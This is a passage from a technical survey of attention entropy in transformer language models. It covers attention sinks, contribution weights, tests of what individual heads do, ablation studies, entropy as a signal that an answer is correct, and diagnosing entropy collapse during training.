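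Reversals are common. Papamichalis and Ruane compared each layer's average entropy with the next layer's in ten trained models. Total entropy and H_rest moved in opposite directions in 9% to 47% of these comparisons, depending on the model. The highest figure came from Llama-3.2-1B, whose heads placed an average of 0.84 of their attention weight on the first token over the first 64 positions.

### Attention given and attention received

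Entropy summarises one row of the attention matrix, whereas detecting a sink means looking down a column, at the weights that many queries give to one token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the weight that the first token receives from all T queries in a text:

ᾱ₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢ₁

"When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models" counts a head as a sink head if its average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold ε of 0.3. A model's sink score is the percentage of its heads above the threshold. On texts of 64 tokens, the score was 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B.

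The score depends on the threshold and the length of the text. Gu and colleagues found that it tends to fall as texts get longer, while very short texts inflate it. Under a causal mask, a head with uniform attention gives the first token a weight of 1/i at query i. This averages 0.34 over a text of eight tokens, so a head with no preference would count as a sink head. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) warns against fixed-threshold comparisons across lengths for this reason. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) uses the average weight itself, called sink mass, and leaves out the first query. Sink mass also distinguishes a head at 0.31 from one at 0.99, which the threshold treats the same.

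Row and column measures can disagree in either direction. A head that always attends to the previous token has zero entropy, but no token receives much more attention than any other. A head that gives 0.4 of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 others counts as a sink head, but its entropy is 6.2 nats, or about 490 effective tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) therefore pairs row entropy with a measure of how concentrated the column totals are. In the language model Pythia-410M, the column measure identified a head whose sink was not the first token.

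*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) introduces entropy collapse as "also known as attention sink" but later separates the two, noting that the sink metric aggregates by column and so discards the row information that entropy keeps. The terms are worth keeping separate too, because in entropy collapse each query's attention may concentrate on a different token, which leaves no sink. A sink is also a normal product of successful training. When Gu and colleagues trained a small LLaMA-style model, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps and grew more pronounced as training continued.

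A healthy run can therefore show a steep fall in total entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane measured entropy across checkpoints of the Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, total entropy fell from 3.63 to 1.52 nats while H_rest changed by 0.6. In the 1-billion-parameter model, total entropy fell by 1.6 nats while H_rest changed by 0.07. They calculated that factors other than H_rest accounted for 30% of the drop in the smallest model, 95% at 1 billion parameters and 79% at 1.4 billion.

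These percentages are rough because changes in H_rest enter the total only after multiplication by 1 − s, so subtracting one change from the other does not give an exact split. The analysis was also exploratory. Papamichalis and Ruane had predicted in advance that a different measure of spread among the non-sink tokens would stay roughly flat, but it did not in the three smallest models. Even so, most of the fall in the larger models came from growing sinks.

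### Contribution weights

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, which determine what a head adds to the model. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a tiny value vector may matter less than one with a weight of 0.1 and a long vector. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights take this into account. Let vⱼ be token j's value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it, and let o be the output, the sum of all the vectors αⱼvⱼ. Token j's contribution weight is

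cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value relative to the output, and the alignment between their directions. The contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. Suppose a content token has an attention weight of 0.3 and a value of length 1, while the sink has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value of length 0.1 pointing the opposite way. The output has length 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23. The content token's contribution weight is 1.30 and the sink's is −0.30, although the sink receives more than twice as much attention.

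This calculation uses the output of a single head. Cunningham and Cirone also define a version that measures each token against the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so that the weights sum to 1 over tokens and heads together. In that version, the first token in LLaMA-8B received 0.708 of the attention but accounted for only 0.142 of the contribution. Their table gives the same values for the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

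They also calculated the entropy of the contribution weights, after taking absolute values and rescaling them to sum to 1. For LLaMA-8B, it was 1.79 nats with the first token and 2.27 without it. This gap of 0.48 nats is about a third of the gap for attention weights, so the sink distorts this entropy much less. Among the remaining tokens, contributions were more concentrated than attention (2.27 nats versus 2.61).

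Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by several measures, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how much prediction worsened in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zeroing the tokens with the largest contribution weights did more damage than zeroing those with the most attention, and zeroing the lowest-ranked tokens did less. This is good evidence that contribution weights identify which ordinary tokens are important, but the evidence is weaker for sinks, because the main comparison protected them from removal. Without that protection, the attention ranking removed the sinks early and the models failed immediately, so a model may still need a token whose contribution weight is small.

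### Do sinks absorb attention or suppress information?

On the passive view, a sink gives a head a place to put attention it does not need. Gu and colleagues describe the first token as a bias on the keys, with a key that lies at a small angle to most queries and so receives a high logit, and a value vector that is short and adds little to the head's output. In their experiments, models with up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks when they used sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, instead of softmax. This is what we would expect if sinks absorb the excess attention that softmax forces a head to assign.

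Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Small attention weights on many ordinary tokens would therefore shift the head's output in the direction their values share, and the sink's value would cancel part of that shift. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found the same geometry in five models from three families. Sink values typically had 0.05 to 0.30 of the usual length, and their median cosine similarity with other values was between −0.1 and −0.2.

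The geometry is well supported, but its purpose is less certain. Cunningham and Cirone point out that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the weight. They model the squared length of the output as

‖o‖² = s²‖v₁‖² + 2s(1 − s)γ + (1 − s)²κ²

where v₁ is the sink's value, κ is the length of the average non-sink value, and γ is the dot product of that average with v₁. Suppose that ordinary values have length 1 and cosines of 0.2 with one another, and that the sink's value has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. For a head that spreads its remaining attention over many tokens, κ² is about 0.2 and γ is −0.04. The output is shortest at s = 0.75, with a length of 0.14, compared with 0.20 at s = 1.

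But if the sink's value were perpendicular to the others, the minimum length would still occur below s = 1, at s = 0.83, where it would be 0.18. An intermediate minimum therefore doesn't by itself indicate opposition, although opposition does make the minimum deeper.

In a more direct test, they shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. If the token were a purely passive store, this should have done no harm, so the result counts against the simplest version of the passive view. But it does not establish that opposition is the reason. In a causal model the first token attends only to itself, so its value is the same in every text that begins with the same token. The rest of the network was trained with that constant in place, so removing it can do harm whatever its direction. Rotating the value vector while keeping its length would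 be a better test of suppression.

Different heads may also use sinks differently. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast a shared vector to many tokens. Their attention patterns look the same, but a do-nothing sink has a very short value vector, while a broadcasting sink has one of ordinary length and gives nearly the same update to every token that attends to it. The paper reports both kinds in the vision transformer DINOv2-G, with do-nothing sinks mostly in the early and middle layers and broadcasting sinks in the deeper ones.

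Zeroing the value of a do-nothing sink had little effect on the model's final representations, whereas removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did affect them. This differs from the LLaMA result, but Cunningham and Cirone changed nearly every layer at once, so a minority of heads that rely on the sink's value could have caused the damage. Vision transformers also have no causal mask, so a sink there can collect information about the whole image, while a fixed first token in a causal language model can broadcast only a constant.

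### Sinks and performance

Removing or disturbing a sink can raise entropy and harm a model. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies parallel context encoding, which saves computation by splitting a long context into pieces and processing each one separately, so that only the final query can attend to all of them. LLaMA-3.1-8B was not trained this way, and its score on synthetic recall tasks with 8,000 tokens fell from 99.5% with the full context to 41% with eight pieces and zero with 32. The query's attention entropy rose, and its correlation with performance across language modelling settings was about 0.95.

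Each piece has its own first token and so creates its own sink. Giving all the pieces a shared prefix lowered the entropy and improved performance, although the entropy remained higher than with full attention. The wording of the prefix hardly mattered, and even a prefix of line breaks worked.

The lower entropy need not mean that the model became more selective. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to one sink and then divides that weight equally among four sinks, its entropy rises by 0.9 × ln 4, or 1.25 nats, with no change in its attention to other tokens. Merging the sinks again would lower it by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues averaged total entropy over all heads and layers, so their figures do not separate this effect from sharper selection. The prefix also changed the size of the keys and logits, so the lower entropy may have accompanied the improvement without causing it. A second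 method, which restricted attention to the two highest-scoring pieces, lowered entropy further but helped mainly on retrieval tasks. The shared prefix was more useful when the model had to learn from many examples in context.

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, treats sinks as a defect. He reports that 31% to 44% of heads in four BLOOM language models, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, attend almost entirely to the first token, but he counts any head whose average weight on that token exceeds 0.50. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 136 of the 384 heads fell between 0.50 and 0.95, and only three exceeded 0.95. A head just over the cut-off could spread the other half of its weight evenly over 100 tokens, which would give it an entropy of about 3 nats.

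Schallon attributes the pattern to the heads with the steepest distance penalties under ALiBi, BLOOM's position method. But by his own formula, the affected heads have weaker penalties, because they have high index numbers and the penalty per token of distance shrinks from 0.71 for the first of 16 heads to 0.004 for the last. A likelier explanation is that a weak penalty lets a head attend to the first token from far away, which a steep penalty would prevent. BLOOM's share of sink heads is also not unusually high. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) classifies 52% to 81% of heads in three other models of about 1 billion parameters as attending to the beginning-of-sequence marker, though the methods differ, so the comparison is loose.

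Schallon reset the affected heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to random weights and retrained them. Afterward, 379 of the 384 heads were below the cut-off. Perplexity improved from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training texts but worsened from 21.5 to 28.8 on separate evaluation prompts. A version retrained on general web text had lower perplexity than the original on held-out web text (29.3 against 32.4) but higher perplexity on the evaluation prompts. Some of the gain could come from the extra training, so the experiment is clearer evidence that sinks can be trained away than that removing them helps.

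### The cost of excluding sinks

Removing the sink can make H_rest misleading when little weight remains. A head that puts 0.999 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others has a total entropy of 0.01 nats but an H_rest of 4.61. Without the sink it looks like a broad head, though it may be doing almost nothing. An average of H_rest also counts this query as heavily as one that gives half its weight to ordinary tokens, which weighting each query by 1 − s corrects. Rounding error can also distort very small remaining weights.

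However, the small weight left for non-sink tokens can still matter. If most value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.1, a sink weight of 0.9 adds a vector of length 0.09, while the other 0.1 of the weight can add one of length up to 0.1. Judging whether the remaining weight matters therefore requires checking the value vectors.

Deleting only the first token would miss sinks that form at other positions. Kiya and colleagues swapped the beginning-of-sequence marker with the token at position 16. In Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads then had a sink at position 16, while 92% still had one at position 1. In Mistral-7B, the share of heads with a sink at position 1 fell from 98% to 17%. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that form in the middle layers, where the main one weakens.

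Always deleting the token with the largest weight would also remove the one relevant word that a retrieval head had found. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking instead for high attention combined with a short value vector. That rule finds do-nothing sinks but would miss broadcasting ones. It also helps with punctuation marks, which can attract attention like a sink while carrying information from the preceding text.

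Neither keeping nor removing the sink is right for every purpose. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that most resembled another head, comparing heads once with the sink and once without it. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to about 2,090 when they included the sink in the comparison and to about 70 when they left it out. In Pythia-1.4B, including the sink worked better, with perplexity rising from 20 to 33, compared with 593 when they left it out.

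The safest practice is to report sink mass, total entropy and entropy without sinks together. The table gives all three for single queries with 101 visible tokens.

| Attention pattern | Sink mass | Total entropy | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the sink, the rest even | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.61 |
| 0.9 on the sink, the rest on one token | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 on the sink, the rest even | 0.40 | 3.44 | 4.61 |
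| All on the previous token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even over all tokens | 0.01 | 4.62 | 4.61 |

No single column distinguishes all five patterns by what the head does with its attention. The first two patterns have total entropy close to that of the previous-token head, and the first, third and fifth have the same entropy without the sink.

The extra figures take little computation. The streaming method already gives H for each query, and the sink's weight is s = exp(a₁ − m)/Λ, where a₁ is its logit and m and Λ are the final running maximum and sum. The entropy without the sink is then (H − h(s))/(1 − s), although this loses precision as s approaches 1. With several sinks, s is their combined weight, and the numerator becomes H − h(s) − sHₛ, where Hₛ is the entropy among the sinks. The rule for excluding tokens should be the same for every head compared.

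## Finding out what a low-entropy head does

Heads with very different jobs can have exactly the same entropy. Take the following text, and count each word and the full stop as one token:

*The dogs by the gate slept. Later the dogs by the cats slept*

The last "slept" can attend to 14 tokens, including itself. Imagine four heads that each put 0.9 of their weight on one token and spread the rest evenly over the other 13:

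- A previous-token head attends to "cats".
- A delimiter head attends to the full stop.
- A subject head attends to the second "dogs", which is a syntactic dependent of the verb.
- A matching-word head attends to the first "slept".

Each head has an entropy of 0.58 nats, or about 1.8 effective tokens, so entropy cannot tell them apart. Normalised entropy and Rényi entropy cannot either, because all three measures use only the sizes of the weights. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes such heads in real models, including one that links "its" to the noun it refers to and "duplicate token" heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current word.

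In this text the four rules pick four different tokens, but in other texts different rules often pick the same token. In "the dogs slept", the subject of "slept" is also the word before it, so even a full map of the attention weights would not show which of those two rules a head follows.

### What Clark and colleagues found in BERT

Clark and colleagues examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

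Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attended very broadly, typically putting no more than 10% of their attention on any single word. If no weight exceeds 0.1, entropy must be at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Among the more focused heads, four put more than half their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next one.

The separator token, which marks the end of each part of the input, received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Uniform attention would give only 1/64 to a token that appears twice in 128. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. For instance, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words other than nouns attend to the separator. The head's average entropy therefore combines both kinds of behaviour.

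To look for syntax, they found the word each word attended to most, ignoring the special tokens, and checked whether a human-annotated parse linked the two. They compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed offset, such as one word to the right.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle to verb | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
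| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but a rule that ignores the words does almost as well. The direct-object head is much better evidence of syntax because it beats its baseline by 47 points. No single head does well on syntax as a whole.

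Parse accuracy is also a poor guide to sharpness. A head counts as correct if the right word gets more weight than any other ordinary word, whether that weight is 0.9 or 0.06.

### Heads with several roles

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, replaced these separate criteria with one statistical test. For each role they listed the tokens that a head with that role should attend to, which they call its sieve. The sieve for a local head, for example, contains the tokens within two places of the current one. They then computed

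β = (average weight on tokens in the sieve) / (average weight on all tokens)

Uniform attention gives β = 1. A head was assigned a role if its mean β over 1,000 texts was significantly above 3. The significance test guards against averages inflated by a few unusual texts, and the paper includes an example of a head whose sample mean is above 3 but which fails the test.

They ran it on versions of BERT fine-tuned for four tasks. On average, 73% of heads had a delimiter role and only 9% had no role. Many heads had several roles, and one head in layer 7 had eight of the nine more detailed roles. About 71% of the syntactic heads were also local.

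Some of this overlap follows from the definitions, because many subjects are next to their verbs and the same weight can count towards both roles. The threshold is also low when a role has few targets. In a text of 128 tokens, a weight of only 0.024 on a single target gives β above 3. Passing the test therefore shows a consistent preference, but most of the head's attention may still go elsewhere.

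Recent work on larger models finds even more mixing. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran the language model Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and divided the attention of each of its 1,024 heads among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. Sinks took 60% of all attention. After he excluded them, the median head's main operation accounted for 23% of what remained.

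The contrast with BERT comes partly from the method. Clark and colleagues counted only the most-attended word, whereas Oskin counted all the non-sink weight. He also pooled his shares over all queries, so a head that switches sharply between functions looks the same as one that mixes them at every query. Entropy would distinguish the two, because it would be low at each query for the switching head and higher for the mixing one.

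A head may combine several functions within its query and key matrices. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrices of two GPT-2 heads into separate directions and finds that these directions have different roles. One seems to favour the grammatically correct reading of an ambiguous sentence.

A low-entropy head may have a simpler role than a high-entropy one. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) identified three heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy was very low on all 11 tasks tested, and four whose entropy was consistently high. The low-entropy heads attended mostly to nearby tokens, while the high-entropy heads attended to tokens relevant to the reasoning. Seven heads are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to use low entropy to shortlist important heads.

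### Tests that change the text

Small edits to a text can distinguish between roles that look the same in a single attention map. The table shows where each of the four imaginary heads should attend from the last "slept" after each edit.

| Edit | Previous-token head | Delimiter head | Subject head | Matching-word head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "quietly" before the last "slept" | "quietly" | Full stop | Second "dogs" | First "slept" |
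| Swap "dogs" and "cats" in the second sentence | "dogs" | Full stop | "cats" | First "slept" |
| Change the first "slept" to "ate" | "cats" | Full stop | Second "dogs" | No target |
| Delete the full stop | "cats" | No target | Second "dogs" | First "slept" |

The swap also identifies a head that attends to the word "dogs" whether or not it is the subject, because that head would still attend to the word in its new position. A head whose target is no longer available will probably attend to an attention sink instead.

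The parse test needs a small change for causal models, because a verb cannot attend to an object that comes after it. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) therefore uses the attention weight from the later word to the earlier one in each pair. It then selects the best head for each relation. With hundreds of heads, one may do well by luck, so it is safer to select heads on one set of sentences and report their accuracy on another.

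*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the distinction between position and content. A head is positional on an input if shuffling the earlier key vectors leaves the logit at each position unchanged, and symbolic if each logit moves with its key vector. The paper measures this by swapping two blocks of the input and using cosine similarity to compare the attention on those blocks before and after the swap.

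Suppose a head gives average weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two blocks. If the weights stay with the positions when the blocks are swapped, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.22. If the weights move with the blocks, the two scores are reversed. But a head with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1 on both. Urrutia and colleagues prove more generally that only uniform attention over the earlier tokens can be both perfectly positional and perfectly symbolic. The scores are therefore most informative for heads with low entropy. A subject head fits neither definition, because it depends on both the words and their order.

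In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was given a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in later layers symbolic. The heads' scores also shifted as the question moved from the first person on the list towards the last, so a head's type depends partly on the input. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) averages the scores over many inputs, which gives a steadier label but hides this variation.

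The same kind of test can show how general a head's function is. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help a model choose between meanings of an ambiguous word, then changed the position or part of speech of the words involved. Heads in a 410-million-parameter model were considerably more robust to these changes than heads in a 14-million-parameter one. The smaller model's heads may have been doing something simpler that happened to help with the original sentences.

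Matching-word heads need a further test, in which the words before the match also match. Oskin found 107 heads in Mistral-7B that responded strongly to an earlier copy of a single token. Of these, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly when the match was longer, so they were sensitive to more than the repeated token. He also compared the heads best at copying from earlier text with a simple rule that selects the earlier copy with the longest match. The heads and the rule selected the same copy only about half the time, which suggests that these heads use information beyond the literal wording.

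### From attention to output

A head with a clear attention pattern may still contribute almost nothing. Contribution weights, which account for the value vectors, show which tokens a head's output comes from, and the length of the output vector roughly indicates how much the head adds.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ways of predicting which heads a model can do without, including low average entropy. In 14 models, they ablated the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The length of a head's output vector relative to the rest of the layer was the best predictor in most models. Low entropy was not the best predictor in any model, on MMLU or on two other benchmarks.

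Selecting heads with the best measure for each model allowed an average of 12% to be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Selecting them by their attention to the first token allowed less than 5% to be removed. The heads were selected separately for each question, so the 12% is not a fixed set of useless heads.

Ablation can find important heads that all the other measurements miss. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), reports one such head in layer 30. The head looked normal on entropy, output length and four other measures, and the researchers discovered its importance only when they removed it.

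Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) and Qwen3-4B (1,152 heads). They compared the effect on MMLU accuracy with each head's sink score, which is its average attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy in any model. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, with occasional drops in accuracy, especially in Gemma. Since strong sink heads have low total entropy, some of a model's lowest-entropy heads may be among those whose removal affects accuracy least.

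The relationship was clearest in the deeper layers. In the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, removing heads with low sink scores also had little effect, so a low score does not show that a head matters. In Llama, some early layers had fairly high scores, yet removing their heads sometimes lowered accuracy, so a high score is a less reliable sign of redundancy in early layers.

A group of heads may also be necessary even if removing it has little effect on MMLU. When Sok and colleagues pruned high-scoring heads together from Qwen3-4B, at a ratio of 12.5%, the model's average on multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Either these heads matter for longer reasoning, or they can cover for one another until too many are gone. Removing heads singly and in groups, on more than one task, would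 help distinguish these explanations.

If setting a head's output to zero makes the model perform worse, the cause may be the loss of a constant part of that output that later layers rely on. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the constant part, so if the model still performs worse, it was more likely using something specific to the input.

### Is attention an explanation?

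*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against explaining a model's output by its attention weights. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, moving all of a head's weight from one to the other makes the attention map look completely different but leaves the head's output, and therefore the model's prediction, the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, sides with them on the grounds that removing particular heads can damage particular abilities. The most defensible version of this reply is that weights describe routing, meaning which tokens a head draws on and in what proportions. Experiments are then needed to test whether the routing affects the output. Ablation removes the whole head, so it can show that the model depends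 on the head's output, but not that it matters which token the head attended to.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested the routing directly on four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had found to attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "flower" or only to "bed", and compared the probabilities of continuations such as "blooming" and "made". The heads have zero entropy in both conditions, which differ only in the word the heads attend to.

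They measured the result on a scale from 0, where the model treats "bed" as the subject, to 1, where it treats "flower" as the subject. The unmodified model averaged 0.94. Forcing all four heads onto the wrong noun lowered the average only to 0.72, so the model still usually preferred continuations that fitted the true subject.

Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads. On the pairs of continuations, the random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12% of statistical resamples, too many to conclude that the subject heads were special. When they used the whole next-word distribution instead, the figure was 3.5%, which is weak evidence for a special role. The model may also get the same information in other ways. The experiment used only 48 English sentences and one small model, so the result may not apply to other kinds of syntax or to larger models.

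Other evidence suggests that the answer varies between models. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) copied the activations of individual heads from one run of a model into another during translation. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head strongly influenced the syntax of the output, while in mGPT the influence was more spread out across heads. A subject head found by its attention pattern is therefore worth testing with an intervention, but the pattern does not predict the result.

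### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Entropy can also be useful without any knowledge of what individual heads do. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used it to predict whether a model's answer was right. For each query in each head, they computed

1 − Σⱼ αⱼ² = 1 − exp(−H₂)

where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. This equals the sum of the softmax derivatives αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), so it measures how easily a change in the logits would move the weights. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.48. They averaged it over the tokens in a section of the text, such as the answer, and then over all the heads, and treated a lower value as a sign of a correct answer.

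They reasoned that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, leaving less room for further change. They checked this on 1,000 trivia questions at five points in the training of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The measure fell more on the questions where the model had improved most, but the effect was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. A head stuck on the wrong token would also have a low value, so a settled pattern may not be correct.

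They tested the method on five models and five sets of questions covering trivia, medicine, mathematics, fact checking and reasoning across several documents. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method averaged 0.736, against 0.685 for the best alternative that needed no training and 0.646 for the entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

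Performance ranged from 0.88 on mathematics to 0.63 on fact checking. It was 0.80 to 0.82 for the three Qwen3 models, 0.73 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to guessing. Next-token entropy reached 0.72 on Llama.

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a classifier on the separate values for each head. This raised the average to 0.867 on new questions from the same dataset, but on a different dataset the classifier did no better than the plain average. The pattern across heads seems to contain information about correctness, but much of it is specific to one kind of question.

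Llama was the only model in the test that did not write out its reasoning before answering, and Ostmeier and colleagues leave its poor result as an open question. Text length may be part of the reason, because a model may reason for longer on questions it finds hard, which gives the answer tokens more text to attend to and tends to raise their entropy. Sink mass could also matter, since a head with 0.9 of its weight on a sink scores at most 0.19 however it divides the rest. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length, with the sink removed, would show how much of the signal comes from how heads attend to the content.

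## Recognising entropy collapse during training

Low attention entropy alone does not show that training is failing, so an engineer has to read the entropy curve together with other measurements from the same run.

### The runs that gave the problem its name

Zhai and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a well-tuned recipe. Early in the run, the loss oscillated, and attention entropy dipped sharply at the same moments. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy collapsed to near zero and training diverged. The recipe was sensitive to changes in its settings. They tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training), and seven diverged.

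The same pattern appeared in very deep models that translate English into German. These models used DeepNorm, which rescales the residual connections so that deep networks can train. Models with up to 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers were stable. With 100 of each, two of three runs diverged, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The entropy curves for layer 95 show the collapse, and gradients did not vanish to any serious extent.

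With normalisation layers placed as in the original transformer, models with 50 or more layers in each of the encoder and decoder failed to train every time. Their gradients vanished, and attention entropy also collapsed in some deep layers, so entropy collapse does not rule out a second fault.

### What to log and what it costs

Entropy is most useful when measured separately for each head, on the same texts and query positions every time, and compared with that head's value a few hundred steps earlier. If a model has 144 heads with an entropy of 3 nats each and one falls to zero, the average drops by only 0.02 nats, which is too little to notice on a plot. An alarm on the lowest entropy of any head would not work either, because a healthy model often has heads that are always near zero.

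Once a head is sharp, the largest logit can show how far the head has gone past the point where softmax saturates, because logits can keep growing while entropy cannot fall below zero.

The spectral norm of the query-key product limits how large the logits can become. If a head's query and key matrices are W_q and W_k, the logit between tokens with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀWxⱼ/√d, where W = W_qᵀW_k. The spectral norm σ₁ of W is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector, so no logit can exceed σ₁‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖/√d. Zhai and colleagues prove that the lowest possible entropy falls as this norm grows.

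The gradient norm helps to distinguish entropy collapse from other kinds of instability. Zhai and colleagues saw two kinds of instability when they trained vision transformers without labels. In one, gradients in the early layers became very large, and freezing the layer that turns image patches into tokens prevented this. In the other, the spectral norm grew, entropy collapsed and accuracy dropped, and freezing that layer did not help.

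The rank of the attention map shows whether different queries attend to different tokens, which entropy ignores. The costs of these measurements vary widely.

| Measurement | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy for each head | Logits for a sample of queries | Under 1% of the head's dot products for 32 queries out of 4,096 |
| Largest logit | Logits for every query | High, unless a sample is enough |
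| Spectral norm | Weights only | A few matrix-vector products for each head |
| Gradient norm | Gradients already in memory | Almost nothing |
| Rank of the map | The whole map for one text | Grows with the cube of text length, so practical only on short texts |

The largest logit is hard to track because FlashAttention does not store the logits. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, point out that reading it requires either changing the attention software or computing the logits again, and they consider both unacceptable in a large run. The company Moonshot nevertheless tracked it when training its language model Kimi K2. Calculating entropy on a sample of queries also gives the largest logit in that sample with no extra computation, but this can miss the true maximum.

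Power iteration estimates the spectral norm with little computation. The program multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector soon points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Zhai and colleagues ran one round per training step, starting from the previous step's vector, and found no benefit from running more. For the query-key product, the program can multiply by W_k and W_qᵀ in turn without forming W.

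### Benign and malignant collapse

Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, compared successful and failed runs of vision transformers and a small GPT model. They made the vision runs fail by leaving out warmup. Entropy fell to zero in the failed runs, which they call malignant collapse. Some attention maps from normal training also had almost zero entropy, which they call benign collapse.

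The table shows an extreme map of each kind for four tokens. Each row lists the weights that one query gives to tokens 1 to 4.

| Query | Benign map | Malignant map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Every row of both maps has zero entropy. The benign map is the 4×4 identity matrix, which has rank 4. Each token attends only to itself, so the head applies the same linear transformation to every token and mixes no information between tokens. The model loses some capacity, but training can continue. The malignant map has rank 1, so every query receives the same value vector.

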